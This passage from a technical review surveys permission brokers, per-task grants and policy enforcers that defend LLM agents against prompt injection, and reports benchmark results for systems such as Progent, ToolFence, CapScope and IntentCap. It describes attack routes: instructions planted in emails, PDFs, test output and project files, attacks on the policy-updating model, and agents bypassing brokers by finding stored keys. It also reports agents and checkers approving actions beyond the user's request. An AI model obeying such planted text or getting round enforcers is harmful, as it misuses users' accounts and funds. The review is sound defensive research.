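The other quarter of the requirements depended on judgment. Code cannot check that an agent keeps a neutral tone or invents no facts. It also cannot reliably enforce "Do not proactively offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it", because customers can ask in many ways. Developers could block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but that would also block it for customers who ask for "some money back".

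These agents also had narrow jobs. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety and found that only five had checkable rules for an agent as a whole, and all five were for domain-specific agents. An airline can list in advance what its agent must never do to a booking, but such a list is much harder to write for an assistant that may receive any request.

### Rules that a model drafts and developers freeze

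Fixed rules can come closer to covering an open-ended assistant if the developer predicts what users will want. In CSAgent, built by Gong and colleagues, a model does this during development. For each function that could cause harm, it predicts the purposes a user might have and drafts conditions for each purpose. For example, if the purpose is to clean up temporary files, the agent may delete only sufficiently old files in designated folders. If the user wants to delete a particular file, the request must name it and the file must not be critical to the system.

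Developers can then review and correct the rules, and the same rules apply to every user. When an application changes or users report a wrong decision, another tool suggests revisions. For the refund assistant, the developers might write one set of conditions for refunds and another for paying bills, but none that permit a payment when the assistant is summarizing the inbox.

A model is still needed at runtime to match the user's request to one of the predicted purposes. It uses the request and trusted data such as settings, so a planted email should not influence the choice, but the model can choose wrongly. CSAgent therefore combines fixed rules with a per-task choice among them.

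Gong and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that gives agents simulated banking, travel, workspace and Slack tasks and plants attacks in the text their tools return. The attack success rate fell from 47.2% to 2.0%. The share of legitimate tasks the agent completed under attack also fell, from 53.8% to 35.5% overall and from 64.8% to 18.1% on the Slack tasks.

The main reason was that many tasks depend on emails or web pages, which the researchers had classed as untrusted. They also ended a task as soon as a check failed. In practice, a user could approve the action or the agent could try again, so the loss in normal use might be smaller.

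### Too loose and too strict

*MetaPermit* (2026) argues that static policies lose utility when a task requires an action nobody anticipated, and that policies that don't account for the user's intent cannot distinguish a refund from a theft. Adding more rules helps only with the cases the rule writers think of.

The same rules can be both too loose and too strict within one task. In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) gave a programming agent a malicious tool that checked code changes as advertised but secretly deleted a system file. None of the handwritten rules from an earlier system, AgentSpec, matched the call, so the tool deleted the file. The same rules blocked seven harmless calls, including ones to run Python scripts and edit source files. Joos and Pradel chose this example to motivate a rival system, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

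Testing rules before use also finds only the faults that the tests cover. Palumbo and colleagues had a model translate an airline's written policy into Datalog five times, and revised each version until its verdicts agreed with a model judge's on recorded decisions. Two versions did as well as the handwritten rules on new tasks, but the other three failed eight trials in total.

Seven of those failures were wrongly blocked cancellations, mainly because the translations required an approved reason for every cancellation, while the original required one only when the customer relied on travel insurance. The recordings contained no cancellation that the airline should have allowed, so a rule that blocked every cancellation would have passed.

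### Two formal policies on the same tasks

How much strict rules interfere with ordinary tasks depends heavily on how precisely someone writes them. Palumbo and colleagues measured this by enforcing two policies on AgentDojo with the same software and model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024. They tested each setup five times, each time with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 runs under attack.

One policy came from an earlier system called FIDES. The policy forbids any consequential action, such as sending a message, once the agent has read untrusted text. It also forbids sending confidential information to anyone not cleared to receive it.

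The other policy, which Palumbo and colleagues wrote themselves, is based on provenance, meaning where each value in a call came from. It checks whether the user requested that kind of action, and whether the recipient or target came from the user's request or another trusted source. An agent that has read a suspicious email is still allowed to write to an address the user typed.

The figures below are for agents that also saw the user's request again after each batch of tool results. This simple defence reduces attacks by itself.

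| Policy | Attack success rate | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| FIDES policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| Provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

Both policies stopped nearly all attacks, but the agent completed almost twice as many ordinary tasks under the provenance policy, which still reduced utility by 21 percentage points. The original FIDES can also hide tool results from the model, so testing its policy alone may understate what the full system can do. The study also included tool lists chosen separately for each task, which belong with the other comparisons of static rules and per-task grants.

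The benchmark counts some attacks as successful when the agent only attempts the attacker's calls. Correcting for calls that FORGE blocked lowered the success rates to 0.3% for the FIDES policy and 0.2% for the provenance policy. All the remaining successful attacks came from a travel task in which the attacker only wanted the agent's answer to recommend a particular hotel. Neither policy could stop these attacks because FORGE checks tool calls but not the final answer.

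The provenance policy was also hard to write. If a user asks an agent to delete the largest file, the enforcer identifies that file from the file listing. But if the agent lists the files again after the deletion, another file is now the largest, and the original rule would let the agent delete that one too. Palumbo and colleagues had to add a rule to prevent this.

The policy also had no rule for checking prices, so in three runs without the repeated request, an attacker got the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris. The user had asked for a hotel on the same dates, but with a price limit.

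After a blocked call, the agent completed its task less often here than in customer service. In the airline and shop tests, it completed the task in 160 of the 199 trials in which FORGE blocked something. Under the provenance policy on AgentDojo, it did so in only 36 of 151 runs without an attack. Many of the blocked calls in customer service were mistakes that the agent could correct, but an assistant with more varied tasks may have no permitted way to do what the user asked.

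### The cost of a payee list

Kodathala used AgentDojo's banking tasks to test a simpler rule, which allowed money to move only to payees on an approved list. The trial used two recent models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each condition had 20 pairings of a user's task with an attack.

No attack succeeded against either model even without a defence, so the trial was a better test of how much the list hinders legitimate work than of how well it protects. The gateway did block seven calls that served the attacker, including two password changes. With no attack under way, utility fell from 100% to 80% on both models because the list blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee. If a single payment accounts for 20 percentage points, the figure probably rests on about five distinct tasks, so the true drop could be quite different. Kodathala calls the gateway a net negative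 for a model that already resisted the attacks.

The blocked payment was an ordinary request, much like a refund to someone the user has never paid before. The user could add the new payee to the list, but someone would have to decide during the task whether the request for an exception came from the user or from an email.

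## What a broker is and what it must be trusted to do

A broker takes a task and returns a grant, the set of capabilities that a working agent may use for that task. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe a grant as part of the user's authority, which the agent receives under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. They distinguish a grant from an approval, in which a person explicitly confirms a sensitive operation or expands the grant.

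For the refund request, a good grant might let the assistant list last week's transactions and make one transfer to someone on that list, for no more than that person paid.

A broker can be a language model, a small classifier, ordinary code or a mixture. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests a broker built around a classifier with 355 million parameters, which is tiny compared with current language models. The classifier reads a description of an office task and predicts which of 15 permissions the task requires.

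### Orchestrators, monitors and gateways

An orchestrator assigns work. In a coding system, it might tell one agent to run the tests and another to edit the source files. Some orchestrators also request permissions for the agents they direct, but assigning an agent a job does not automatically give it access to the files.

A monitor watches what an agent does with access it already has. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a monitor that compares each tool call with a plan of the task. If the audit flags a call, a second model uses the user's objective, the plan and the earlier calls to decide whether that call is necessary. If the monitor misses a theft, nothing else stops the theft, because the agent already has the tool for sending money.

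A gateway that applies static rules can look even more like a broker. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system in which the agent proposes a call and declares its purpose. If the call passes the policy, the system issues a signed token for that action, and a second component verifies the token before the call goes through. In the paper's banking example, the token lasts 30 seconds and works once.

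However, developers write this policy in advance for a whole domain, such as banking, and the agent chooses which purpose to declare. An assistant asked to summarise an inbox could therefore request a transfer by declaring that it is paying a bill. AgentCap would still block the transfer if the recipient's details came only from an untrusted email, but that rule is the same for every task.

On AgentDojo, AgentCap cut the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 33.2% to zero and lowered utility by 7.2 percentage points when there were no attacks. But Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao could consult the benchmark's task descriptions when they wrote the policies, which nobody can do for a general assistant. They also did not test attackers who adapt to the defence.

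### From a task to a grant

A broker's work on a task has seven steps:

1. The broker receives the task from the user or another trusted source.
2. It gathers context, but leaves out anything an attacker could have written.
3. A model or another program proposes a grant.
4. Ordinary code checks that the proposal stays within the limits that the user and the organisation have set.
5. The broker issues the grant and stores it where the agent cannot change it.
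6. The enforcer compares every call with the grant.
7. The broker revokes the grant when the task ends, the time runs out or something goes wrong.

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, a broker for coding agents that follows this sequence closely. When a developer asks for a bug fix, a model receives the request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. It predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code turns the prediction into permissions and freezes them before any agent opens a file.

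Each permission consists of an effect (read, write or execute) and a test on the call's arguments. A call goes ahead only if the agent holds a permission for that effect and the arguments pass its test. For example, an agent with permission to write in the `src` folder can edit `src/parser.py`, but it can't use a path that starts in `src` and leads back out, because the enforcer works out the real destination first. Permission to run the test program `pytest` doesn't cover a command that runs `pytest` and then sends data over the internet.

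Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python repairs. They hid an instruction in one of five places, such as a project's documentation or the output of its tests, and ran each setup 75 times. Agents carried out the hidden instruction 47 times with no restrictions, 46 times under fixed rules and three times with CapScope. With CapScope, agents completed the repair in 68 runs, compared with 72 for the unrestricted agents, but took more than twice as long on average, partly because they kept retrying blocked actions.

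Most of the improvement came from giving each sub-agent its own part of the grant. When all the agents shared one grant written for the task, the injected action still ran 33 times. The repair required permission to edit source files, so the agent that read the poisoned test output had that permission too.

The last step, revocation, can be gradual. AgentCap gives each agent a trust score that starts at 0.8. Every anomaly, such as a refused request, cuts the score by 30%, and normal behaviour slowly restores it. By default, the agent loses its write permissions after two anomalies in a row and all its permissions after a third. Revocation only affects later calls, so it cannot bring back money the agent has already sent.

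### A tool list, an enforced permission or a credential

The simplest thing a broker can issue is a shorter list of tools to be shown to the model. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a gateway that derives this list from the user's request. If the user asks for a summary, the list might contain only tools that read or transform text. The gateway can remove tools from the developer's original list but never add any. An agent might still try to call a hidden tool by name, so a separate check can deny the call.

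Many developers rely on the list alone. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three can limit which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the values in a particular call are authorised. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant account, LangChain carried out a call that redirected the merchant's payouts to an attacker. The tool was on the list and the account number was in a valid format. Mellafe Zuvic scripted the call, so the demonstration does not show how often models make such calls.

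An enforced permission covers the values passed to a tool as well as the tool itself. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains why ordinary access tokens are too coarse for this. OAuth is the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens, and its permissions cover types of operation rather than the particular operation a task needs.

Tool lists and enforced permissions work only while the enforcer stands between the agent and the service. A credential, such as the key to an online account, works wherever the service accepts it, and OAuth tokens typically work for anyone who has a copy. Software that holds many credentials is therefore an attractive target. In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a program that companies use to route requests to AI providers, and stole credentials from the machines that ran it. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) cites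 an estimate that the wider campaign affected about 500,000 corporate identities.

Hartman proposes a broker that keeps long-lived keys in a vault the agent cannot reach. The agent submits a signed request that specifies the service, the action and how long it needs access. One component approves the request, refuses it or refers it to a person. If the answer is yes, a separate component uses the stored key on the agent's behalf in one of three ways:

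- **Proxy:** The agent sends its call to the broker, which adds the real key and forwards the call. The agent never holds a credential for the service, but every call takes longer and the broker can become a bottleneck.
- **Short-lived token:** The broker uses the key to obtain a narrower token that expires within seconds or minutes. The agent then calls the service directly.
- **Wrapped key:** The broker gives the agent the long-lived key and schedules its cancellation. Hartman discourages this, because the key remains valid if the cancellation fails.

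The short-lived token is the recommended method, so the agent usually holds a real credential for a while. The agent signs each call with a private key tied to the token, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker that protects tokens in a similar way, by tying each one to a single agent's identity.

CB4A's approval step ignores the agent's explanation of why it needs access, because a hijacked agent could write a persuasive one. The explanation is only logged for later investigation. Hartman instead bases approval on the agent's identity, the access it requests, the written policy and its past behaviour. Ignoring the explanation removes one line of attack, but it also means that CB4A cannot use the wording of a task to tell a refund from an inbox summary. CB4A could deliver the credentials chosen by a broker that reads the task,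 but it could not choose them itself.

The proposal is an Internet-Draft, which is a working document and not a standard, and Hartman's version was due to expire on 30 September 2026. A newer draft by Sweeney, valid until January 2027, would keep users' OAuth tokens hidden from agents. Withdrawing a permission under Sweeney's draft would also withdraw any permissions derived from it.

### Why the proposer should not decide

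Interpreting a request takes judgment, which is why brokers use language models. But models can write permissions that look correct yet are too broad. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) found that models often drop qualifying phrases such as "for their team". The baseline method left out the ownership condition in 60% of the rules that needed one, and the condition on an item's status in 44%. The faulty rules still compiled, so a check for valid code would not have caught them.

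Separate deterministic code can limit the damage. In *ToolFence*, a model drafts the grant, but the host software replaces the model's description of each tool with one that developers have reviewed. The model therefore cannot get a money transfer approved by labelling it a harmless look-up.

The code can only compare a proposal with limits it already has. It can confirm that a file is inside the project or that a repository's name appears in the user's message, but not that the task requires access to either. If the model proposes write access to a whole folder within those limits when the task needs only one file, the code approves it.

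Mellafe Zuvic argues that no part of a policy should come from a model, even when developers draft it in advance, because an injection that corrupts a call could also corrupt the permission meant to stop it. This would rule out any broker that uses a model to interpret requests. The argument is strong against a model that has read an attacker's text but weaker against CapScope's model, which finishes its work before anyone opens the project's files. The limits CapScope sets still depend on that model's prediction.

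CB4A separates duties for another reason, to limit what an attacker gains by taking over one component. The component that approves requests never handles keys. A separate component handles them and makes no policy decisions. An attacker who takes over the approving component could therefore approve requests but could not read the vault.

### IntentCap and the GitHub issue

Zheng and colleagues designed a broker called IntentCap for cases like their PDF example, in which hidden text is meant to change the repository where an agent files a GitHub issue. A GitHub issue is an entry in a project's public or private list of problems and tasks. IntentCap's main rule is that each detail of a capability can come from only one kind of source.

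| Source | What it may supply | In the PDF task |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Goal, selected files, destinations, approvals | The two PDFs and the repository `org/proj` |
| Workflow instructions | Procedure | Extract the tables, save them, file the issue |
| Tool descriptions | Form of the call, scope of the credential | How to create an issue |
| Results during the task | Observed values | The contents of the tables |

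IntentCap first labels each input by its source. It then works out the most the user has authorised, using structured parts of the message such as selected files and named destinations. A language model proposes a lease, a short-lived capability for a particular operation. The lease can narrow what the user authorised, for example by covering fewer destinations, but can never widen it.

The lease for the GitHub issue lets the agent create one issue in `org/proj` and then expires. It also records which words in the user's message the repository's name came from. Zheng and colleagues call this record a witness. Deterministic code checks the witness before the agent creates the issue. If the hidden text gets the model to propose `attacker/repo`, the code finds no matching words in the user's message and blocks the request. The PDFs can still influence the body of the issue, because that part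 of the lease only carries data.

Zheng and colleagues tested the checker by replaying events from four benchmarks. In 3,746 security-sensitive events, it never allowed an action it should have blocked. In a separate test of usefulness, it covered all 3,813 legitimate actions.

They also merged the four sources into a single trusted category to test whether the separation mattered. The checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have denied, or 94%. Merging the sources in pairs produced error rates of 43% to 50%. Part of this effect is to be expected, since many prompt injections work by getting a value from a document into a field that only the user should fill. Still, the results are good evidence that the separation matters.

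A replay tests the checker's verdict on a prepared event. It can't show whether a working agent would finish the task or what an attacker would try next. Zheng and colleagues did not test live attacks, measure the delay, or try adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and aims at its weak points. The labelling would be an obvious target, because a document mislabelled as the user's own words could name any repository. The prototype does not let documents that users paste into their messages supply destinations or approvals.

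The refund would be harder for IntentCap to handle than the GitHub issue, because the payer's name comes from the bank's records, and IntentCap does not let results obtained during the task authorise a destination. Zheng and colleagues allow for "user-authorized selectors", which might cover "the person who sent me money last week", but they do not develop the idea.

### ToolFence and values that emerge later

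*ToolFence* has an explicit way to handle the refund. Its grants treat each value in a call as one of three types:

- **Attested:** The value must match one in the user's request or in a trusted record.
- **Derived:** The value must come from a specified field in the results of a specified tool.
- **Free:** The agent may choose the value.

For the refund, the grant could require the recipient to come from the "sender" field in the list of transactions and leave the payment's reference text unrestricted. The grant also allows only one transfer, so the agent can't pay the same person twice. The model that drafts the grant reads only the user's request and tool descriptions that developers have reviewed. If the draft omits a permission for a legitimate step, a separate model can review that permission and add it while the task runs.

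With Alibaba's Qwen3-max as the agent, ToolFence cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 21.2% to zero, while utility without attacks fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. It did less well on AgentLAB, a benchmark whose attacks unfold over many steps, where it cut the attack success rate from 76.3% to 29.4%.

Its developers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, using Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on another benchmark. Without the checks on values, the attack success rate rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the reviewer barely changed the attack success rate, but utility under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% of an agent with no defence. The value checks provided most of the security, and the permissions added later made the system usable.

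### Poisoned task descriptions

These designs all assume that the task description is trustworthy. That assumption is reasonable when the user types the description, but less so when it comes from a support ticket, a forwarded email or another agent. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier "will faithfully over-grant on a poisoned description".

A ToolFence test on banking tasks shows how this can happen even with precise checks. A grant that specified only the tool let through 89% of unauthorised calls, and the full set of checks let through 6%. All five remaining errors came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a "new landlord". The checks worked as designed, because the account number matched the request, but tracing where a value came from doesn't help if someone has already deceived the user.

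An attacker can also influence a description that an agent writes. All three successful attacks on CapScope came through a project file of agent instructions, which the system loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues attribute some of the failures to grants that were wider than the sub-agent's job required. In other cases, they say, the planted text changed how the orchestrator described the job, and the sub-agent received a permission the attacker wanted. The limits frozen at the start still applied, but they were wide enough to allow the action.

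Noyan's system also has a layer that gives each department a fixed set of permissions and another that prohibits certain combinations. Neither depends on the task description, but they would not make up for a deceived classifier. With the classifier disabled, the prohibitions removed 11.5–13.6% of the permissions, weighted by risk, in three departments and none in the other three. The prohibitions also blocked 6–31% of legitimate tasks in the departments they affected.

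### Vague requests

An honest request can also leave a broker without enough information. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that the user may know nothing about security. The request itself may not determine which access is appropriate. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an assistant preparing a report from approved records can process them locally or send them to an outside service. A user who asked for the report has not necessarily agreed to have the records sent out.

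Brokers make many mistakes even on fairly well-defined tasks. Noyan tested the classifier on 100 tasks from a fictional company whose written policy determined the right answers. At its standard setting, the classifier over-granted on 23% of tasks and under-granted on 21%. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model, over-granted on 42% and under-granted on 11%.

Before the test, Noyan set two minimum conditions for real use. A model had to under-grant on fewer than 10% of tasks, and its average precision had to be at least 0.90, meaning that about nine in ten of the permissions it granted were ones the task needed. Neither model met both conditions at any setting. Some of the errors came from how the permissions were defined. Permission to read the database covers both harmless and highly sensitive records, and it accounted for a quarter of the classifier's over-grants at the setting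 Noyan recommends. Splitting it into narrower permissions would probably help more than improving the classifier.

A cautious broker can grant few permissions at first and let the agent or user ask for more. This only works if someone is available to answer those requests. Bouras and colleagues switched off user approval in their experiment, and two of CapScope's seven unsuccessful repairs failed because the model had left out permission to edit the source file.

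### Shared blind spots

If the broker and the agent use similar language models, the same misleading text might fool both. A broker that reads only trusted context avoids much of this risk, because it never sees text such as an email planted by an attacker. The risk returns when a model reviews the agent's requests for more permissions during the task, because those requests may already reflect the attacker's plan.

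Review by a second model is less useful when both models work from the same false premise. ToolFence provides the nearest evidence for this. On AgentLAB, attackers spread their instructions over several records so that a harmful action looked like a necessary step in the task. The reviewer, a separate model that did not take part in the task, sometimes approved permissions that were too broad.

It is less clear whether using the same model for the broker and the agent makes this worse. ToolFence's broker used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini throughout. The attack success rate on AgentLAB was 20.1% when the agent was also GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 29.4% for Qwen3-max and 38.3% for Llama 3.3 70B. This is the opposite of what we would expect from shared blind spots, but some models may be easier for attackers to mislead than others, so the comparison does not settle the question. A better test would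 keep the agent the same and change only the broker's model.

### Ways around the enforcer

A grant, like a fixed rule, can only control actions that pass through the enforcer. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy from computer networks, a "sidecar" program that runs beside each agent and intercepts all its messages and outside calls. The agent can reach nothing by default, and each task opens a narrow set of connections that the system can revoke. A separate control plane, which the agent cannot reach, sets the rules.

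Hartman describes how an agent might bypass a credential broker by finding a key in a configuration file or in another program's memory and calling the service directly. Hartman's remedy is to keep real keys off the agent's machine and have the network block direct connections. But an agent with a short-lived token is supposed to call the service directly, so Hartman also suggests intermediaries that check outgoing calls for a valid token.

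Permitted actions can have effects that the enforcer never checks. When CapScope allows an agent to run `pytest`, `pytest` runs the project's own code, some of which an attacker may have written. Bouras and colleagues therefore still recommend a sandbox around the whole process. OpenAI's containment failure in July 2026 showed that such barriers can fail.

The broker's own software is a target too, especially if it stores keys for many agents. Hartman rates a takeover of the component that handles keys as the most serious threat to CB4A. The design erases each key from memory as soon as the new token is ready, but the component needs the key in memory to create the token, and an attacker who controls the component can copy the key during that time.

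## Grants that change while the task runs

Suppose a user tells an assistant to do whatever an email from Alice asks. Nobody can know which tools that will take until the assistant opens the email. A grant fixed beforehand would either stop the assistant after it read the email or have to cover almost anything Alice might ask for. A revisable grant can start with permission to find the email and widen afterwards. The danger is that a stranger's email, which reaches the assistant through the same tool as Alice's, can also ask for something the grant does not allow.

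According to *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026), the key security problem for agents whose permissions change during a task is telling legitimate updates from malicious ones. One response, the Progent system, lets a model propose changes as the agent works and requires approval for any that add permissions. Another, Sapien, sets at the start which later information may affect the permissions, and how.

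### How Progent detects a wider grant

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) represents the grant as a list of rules, called a policy. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool and can set conditions on the arguments, such as `to = alice`. Rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it, and the enforcer blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent then gets an error message with the reason and a reminder of the user's task.

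The policy changes as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, a model writes the first policy from the user's request and the tools' descriptions.
2. After each call, the model decides whether the policy might need to change. It sees the call but not the result, so text planted in that result cannot influence this decision.
3. If a change might be necessary, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy, P′.
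4. A solver, an ordinary program for settling questions of logic, checks whether the current policy P already allows every call that P′ would allow.
5. If it does, P′ takes effect automatically. If not, the change needs approval.

If A(P) is the set of all calls that P allows, the test in step 4 is A(P′) ⊆ A(P). The software runs this test by turning both policies into logical formulas, because some tools, such as one for sending messages, accept too many different calls to list. For each tool, the solver looks for a set of arguments that P′ allows and P does not. Suppose P allows payments of up to £50. Lowering the limit to £40 is a narrowing because no such arguments exist, while raising it to £60 is an expansion because a payment of £55 is a counterexample.

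In the example that Shi and colleagues use, Alice's email tells the assistant to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The policy develops like this:

| What the agent has just learned | Proposed change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user's request | Allow a search for Alice's email | First policy |
| The contents of Alice's email | Add reading emails, looking up Slack details and sending Slack messages | Expansion, needs approval |
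| The user's Slack name is `alice` | Limit Slack messages to `alice` | Narrowing, automatic |
| A planted line says to forward the inbox to `eve@evil.com` | Add sending email, if the line fools the model | Expansion, needs approval |

The model may detect the planted line and propose no change. If it misses the line, the solver still classes the proposed change as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it. The enforcer then blocks the email to Eve, and the assistant posts its summary as planned.

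Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink or stay the same, because every automatic change has to pass the test. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. It prevents the system from adding permissions without approval, but attackers can still exploit the existing ones. In the example, the assistant could message anyone on Slack until it found the user's Slack name, so a planted instruction that it read between the approval and that point could have redirected the summary. An automatic narrowing can also use the wrong value. If an attacker could alter the Slack name that the look-up returned, the solver would accept a policy limited to the attacker's account, because the earlier policy already allowed messages to everyone.

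### Swapping one permission for another

Some changes remove one permission and add another. Suppose the current policy P allows the assistant to read emails and to send Slack messages to `alice`. The model proposes a policy P′ that drops the Slack permission and allows sending email to `alice@gmail.com` instead. The solver finds an email to Alice that P′ allows and P blocks, so A(P′) is not a subset of A(P), and the change needs approval. Counting permissions would miss this because both policies contain two.

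This is the right result for security, because an attacker could otherwise trade a harmless permission for a dangerous one. A small drawback is that the removal has to wait for approval along with the addition, because Progent accepts or holds back the new policy as a whole. If the approver refuses, the assistant keeps a Slack permission that it may no longer need. A broker could avoid this by applying the removal at once and asking only about the addition.

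### Tests with every expansion approved

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten kinds of agent, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Utility stayed about the same on both. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools with names and descriptions that closely resembled those of the tools the task required. Handwritten rules, which drew on extra knowledge of which tools to trust, stopped those attacks too.

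In these main tests, the software approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a user who agrees to everything, so the solver's verdict blocked nothing. The results show that a model can write and revise sensible policies, even while it reads text from attackers, but the tests didn't cover the guarantee that is Progent's main theoretical appeal. Shi and colleagues also left out two AgentDojo attacks that only steer the agent towards a particular hotel, a kind of attack that Palumbo and colleagues' policies could not stop either.

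A further comparison on AgentDojo varied who or what handled the changes:

| Setting | Treatment of changes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | The first policy stays in force throughout | 2.5% |
| Automatic denial | Narrowings apply and expansions do not | Slightly below 1.0% |
| Automatic approval | All changes apply | 1.0% |
| Manual approval | A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

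Most of the protection came from the first policy, an ordinary per-task grant. It removed all but 2.5 of the original 39.9 percentage points, and revisions removed another point and a half. Automatic approval also gave better utility than no updates, as expected when some tasks need permissions that nobody could foresee.

Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so Shi and colleagues conclude that approval would take little of a user's time. That figure depends heavily on the benchmark. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something, so the agents seldom had a reason to ask for more permissions. Every task in AgentDyn's own benchmark requires such a change, and the tasks include legitimate instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that tells the agent to log in first. With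 Progent, agents completed far fewer tasks there. Li and colleagues attribute this to the larger sets of tools, which average 33 per task compared with 20 in AgentDojo and make accurate permissions harder to write. An assistant that often gets requests like the one about Alice's email would probably need approval for much more than 6% of its proposed changes.

Other groups have found greater drawbacks on AgentDojo itself. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a full run in which 24 of 629 attacks succeeded against Progent (3.8%) and the agent completed 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) ran Progent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on part of the benchmark. Attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, but utility under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task took about 15 times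 as many calls to the model. The same small model also wrote the policies, which may account for some of the lost utility.

### Attacks on the update itself

An attacker who knows that a model revises the policy can target that model as well as the agent. Shi and colleagues tested this by adding to the planted instruction a line that told the model to update the policy and permit the necessary tools. This attack and two similar ones raised the attack success rate only marginally, even when every policy expansion was approved.

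Narisetty and colleagues tried disguising the attacker's action as a routine, already authorised step. This attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the ordinary one. They suspect that the disguise made the instruction less persuasive to the agent, so the lower rate may be due more to a weaker attack than to Progent.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test. It used a model to rewrite planted instructions repeatedly and keep whatever worked. Five defences had held the success rate of standard attacks close to zero on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but the rewritten attacks got through all of them except Progent. However, the attacker did not know which defence it faced, so it could not target Progent's updates specifically.

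Ma and colleagues also found that, across the defences they tested, attacks succeed much more often when the user doesn't name an action and the agent has to work it out from what it reads. Unfortunately, revisable grants are most useful for those tasks.

### Careless approvals

Manual approval reduced attacks to zero in the Progent tests, but the reviewer knew what to look for and, for example, never allowed payments without a limit on the recipient. Most people who review permission prompts are less careful. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of these prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

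Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work and each saw one clearly dangerous command in place of a normal prompt. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to be careful, but that does not explain the drop in refusals during a session.

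Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping the review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to the trouble in 105. In 80 reports, the users had switched to approving everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not give them enough information to decide. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine whatever the script contains.

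Progent should do better than a system that prompts the user about every call, because it prompts only to expand the agent's permissions. People may also pay more attention to a proposal than to a single command. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject plans for many reasons unrelated to security, but the difference suggests that they read the plans.

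The alternative is to let another model approve expansions. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the company had put to the testers, and the company used this result to justify making the checker the default. Yet *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that the checkers in three widely used coding agents wrongly approved 54–93% of actions that went beyond the user's request. These findings are compatible because an action outside the task can look ordinary, unlike an obviously dangerous command such as deleting a database, and the request often leaves out the information a checker would need to recognise it. A broker's approver mostly has to judge these ordinary-looking actions.

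### Making each approval smaller

A careless approval does less harm if it covers fewer actions. *Trident* (2026) separates permission for one call from a change to the grant. If the user approves a payment, the agent may make that exact payment once and must ask again to repeat it. A user who wants to allow further payments to the same supplier can request an amendment to the grant that lasts for the rest of the task. A model drafts the amendment from the user's words and other trusted material, ordinary code checks it against fixed outer limits, and the user confirms the result.

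Trident also reduces the number of decisions the user has to make. If every value in a call came from a trusted source, the software approves the call without showing it to the user. If the call breaks the outer limits, the software refuses it without asking the user, who might approve it by mistake. In the remaining cases, the user sees each value in the call with a label showing whether its source is trusted.

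*ToolFence* uses a similar one-call approach. When the enforcer blocks a call that the grant does not cover, the software records the exact arguments as a pending proposal. Text from a tool cannot approve the proposal. If the reviewer approves it, the agent must propose the call again, and the enforcer checks it as usual. These approvals are much narrower than the one in the Slack example, where a single decision let the assistant message anyone.

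### Sapien's policies over sequences of calls

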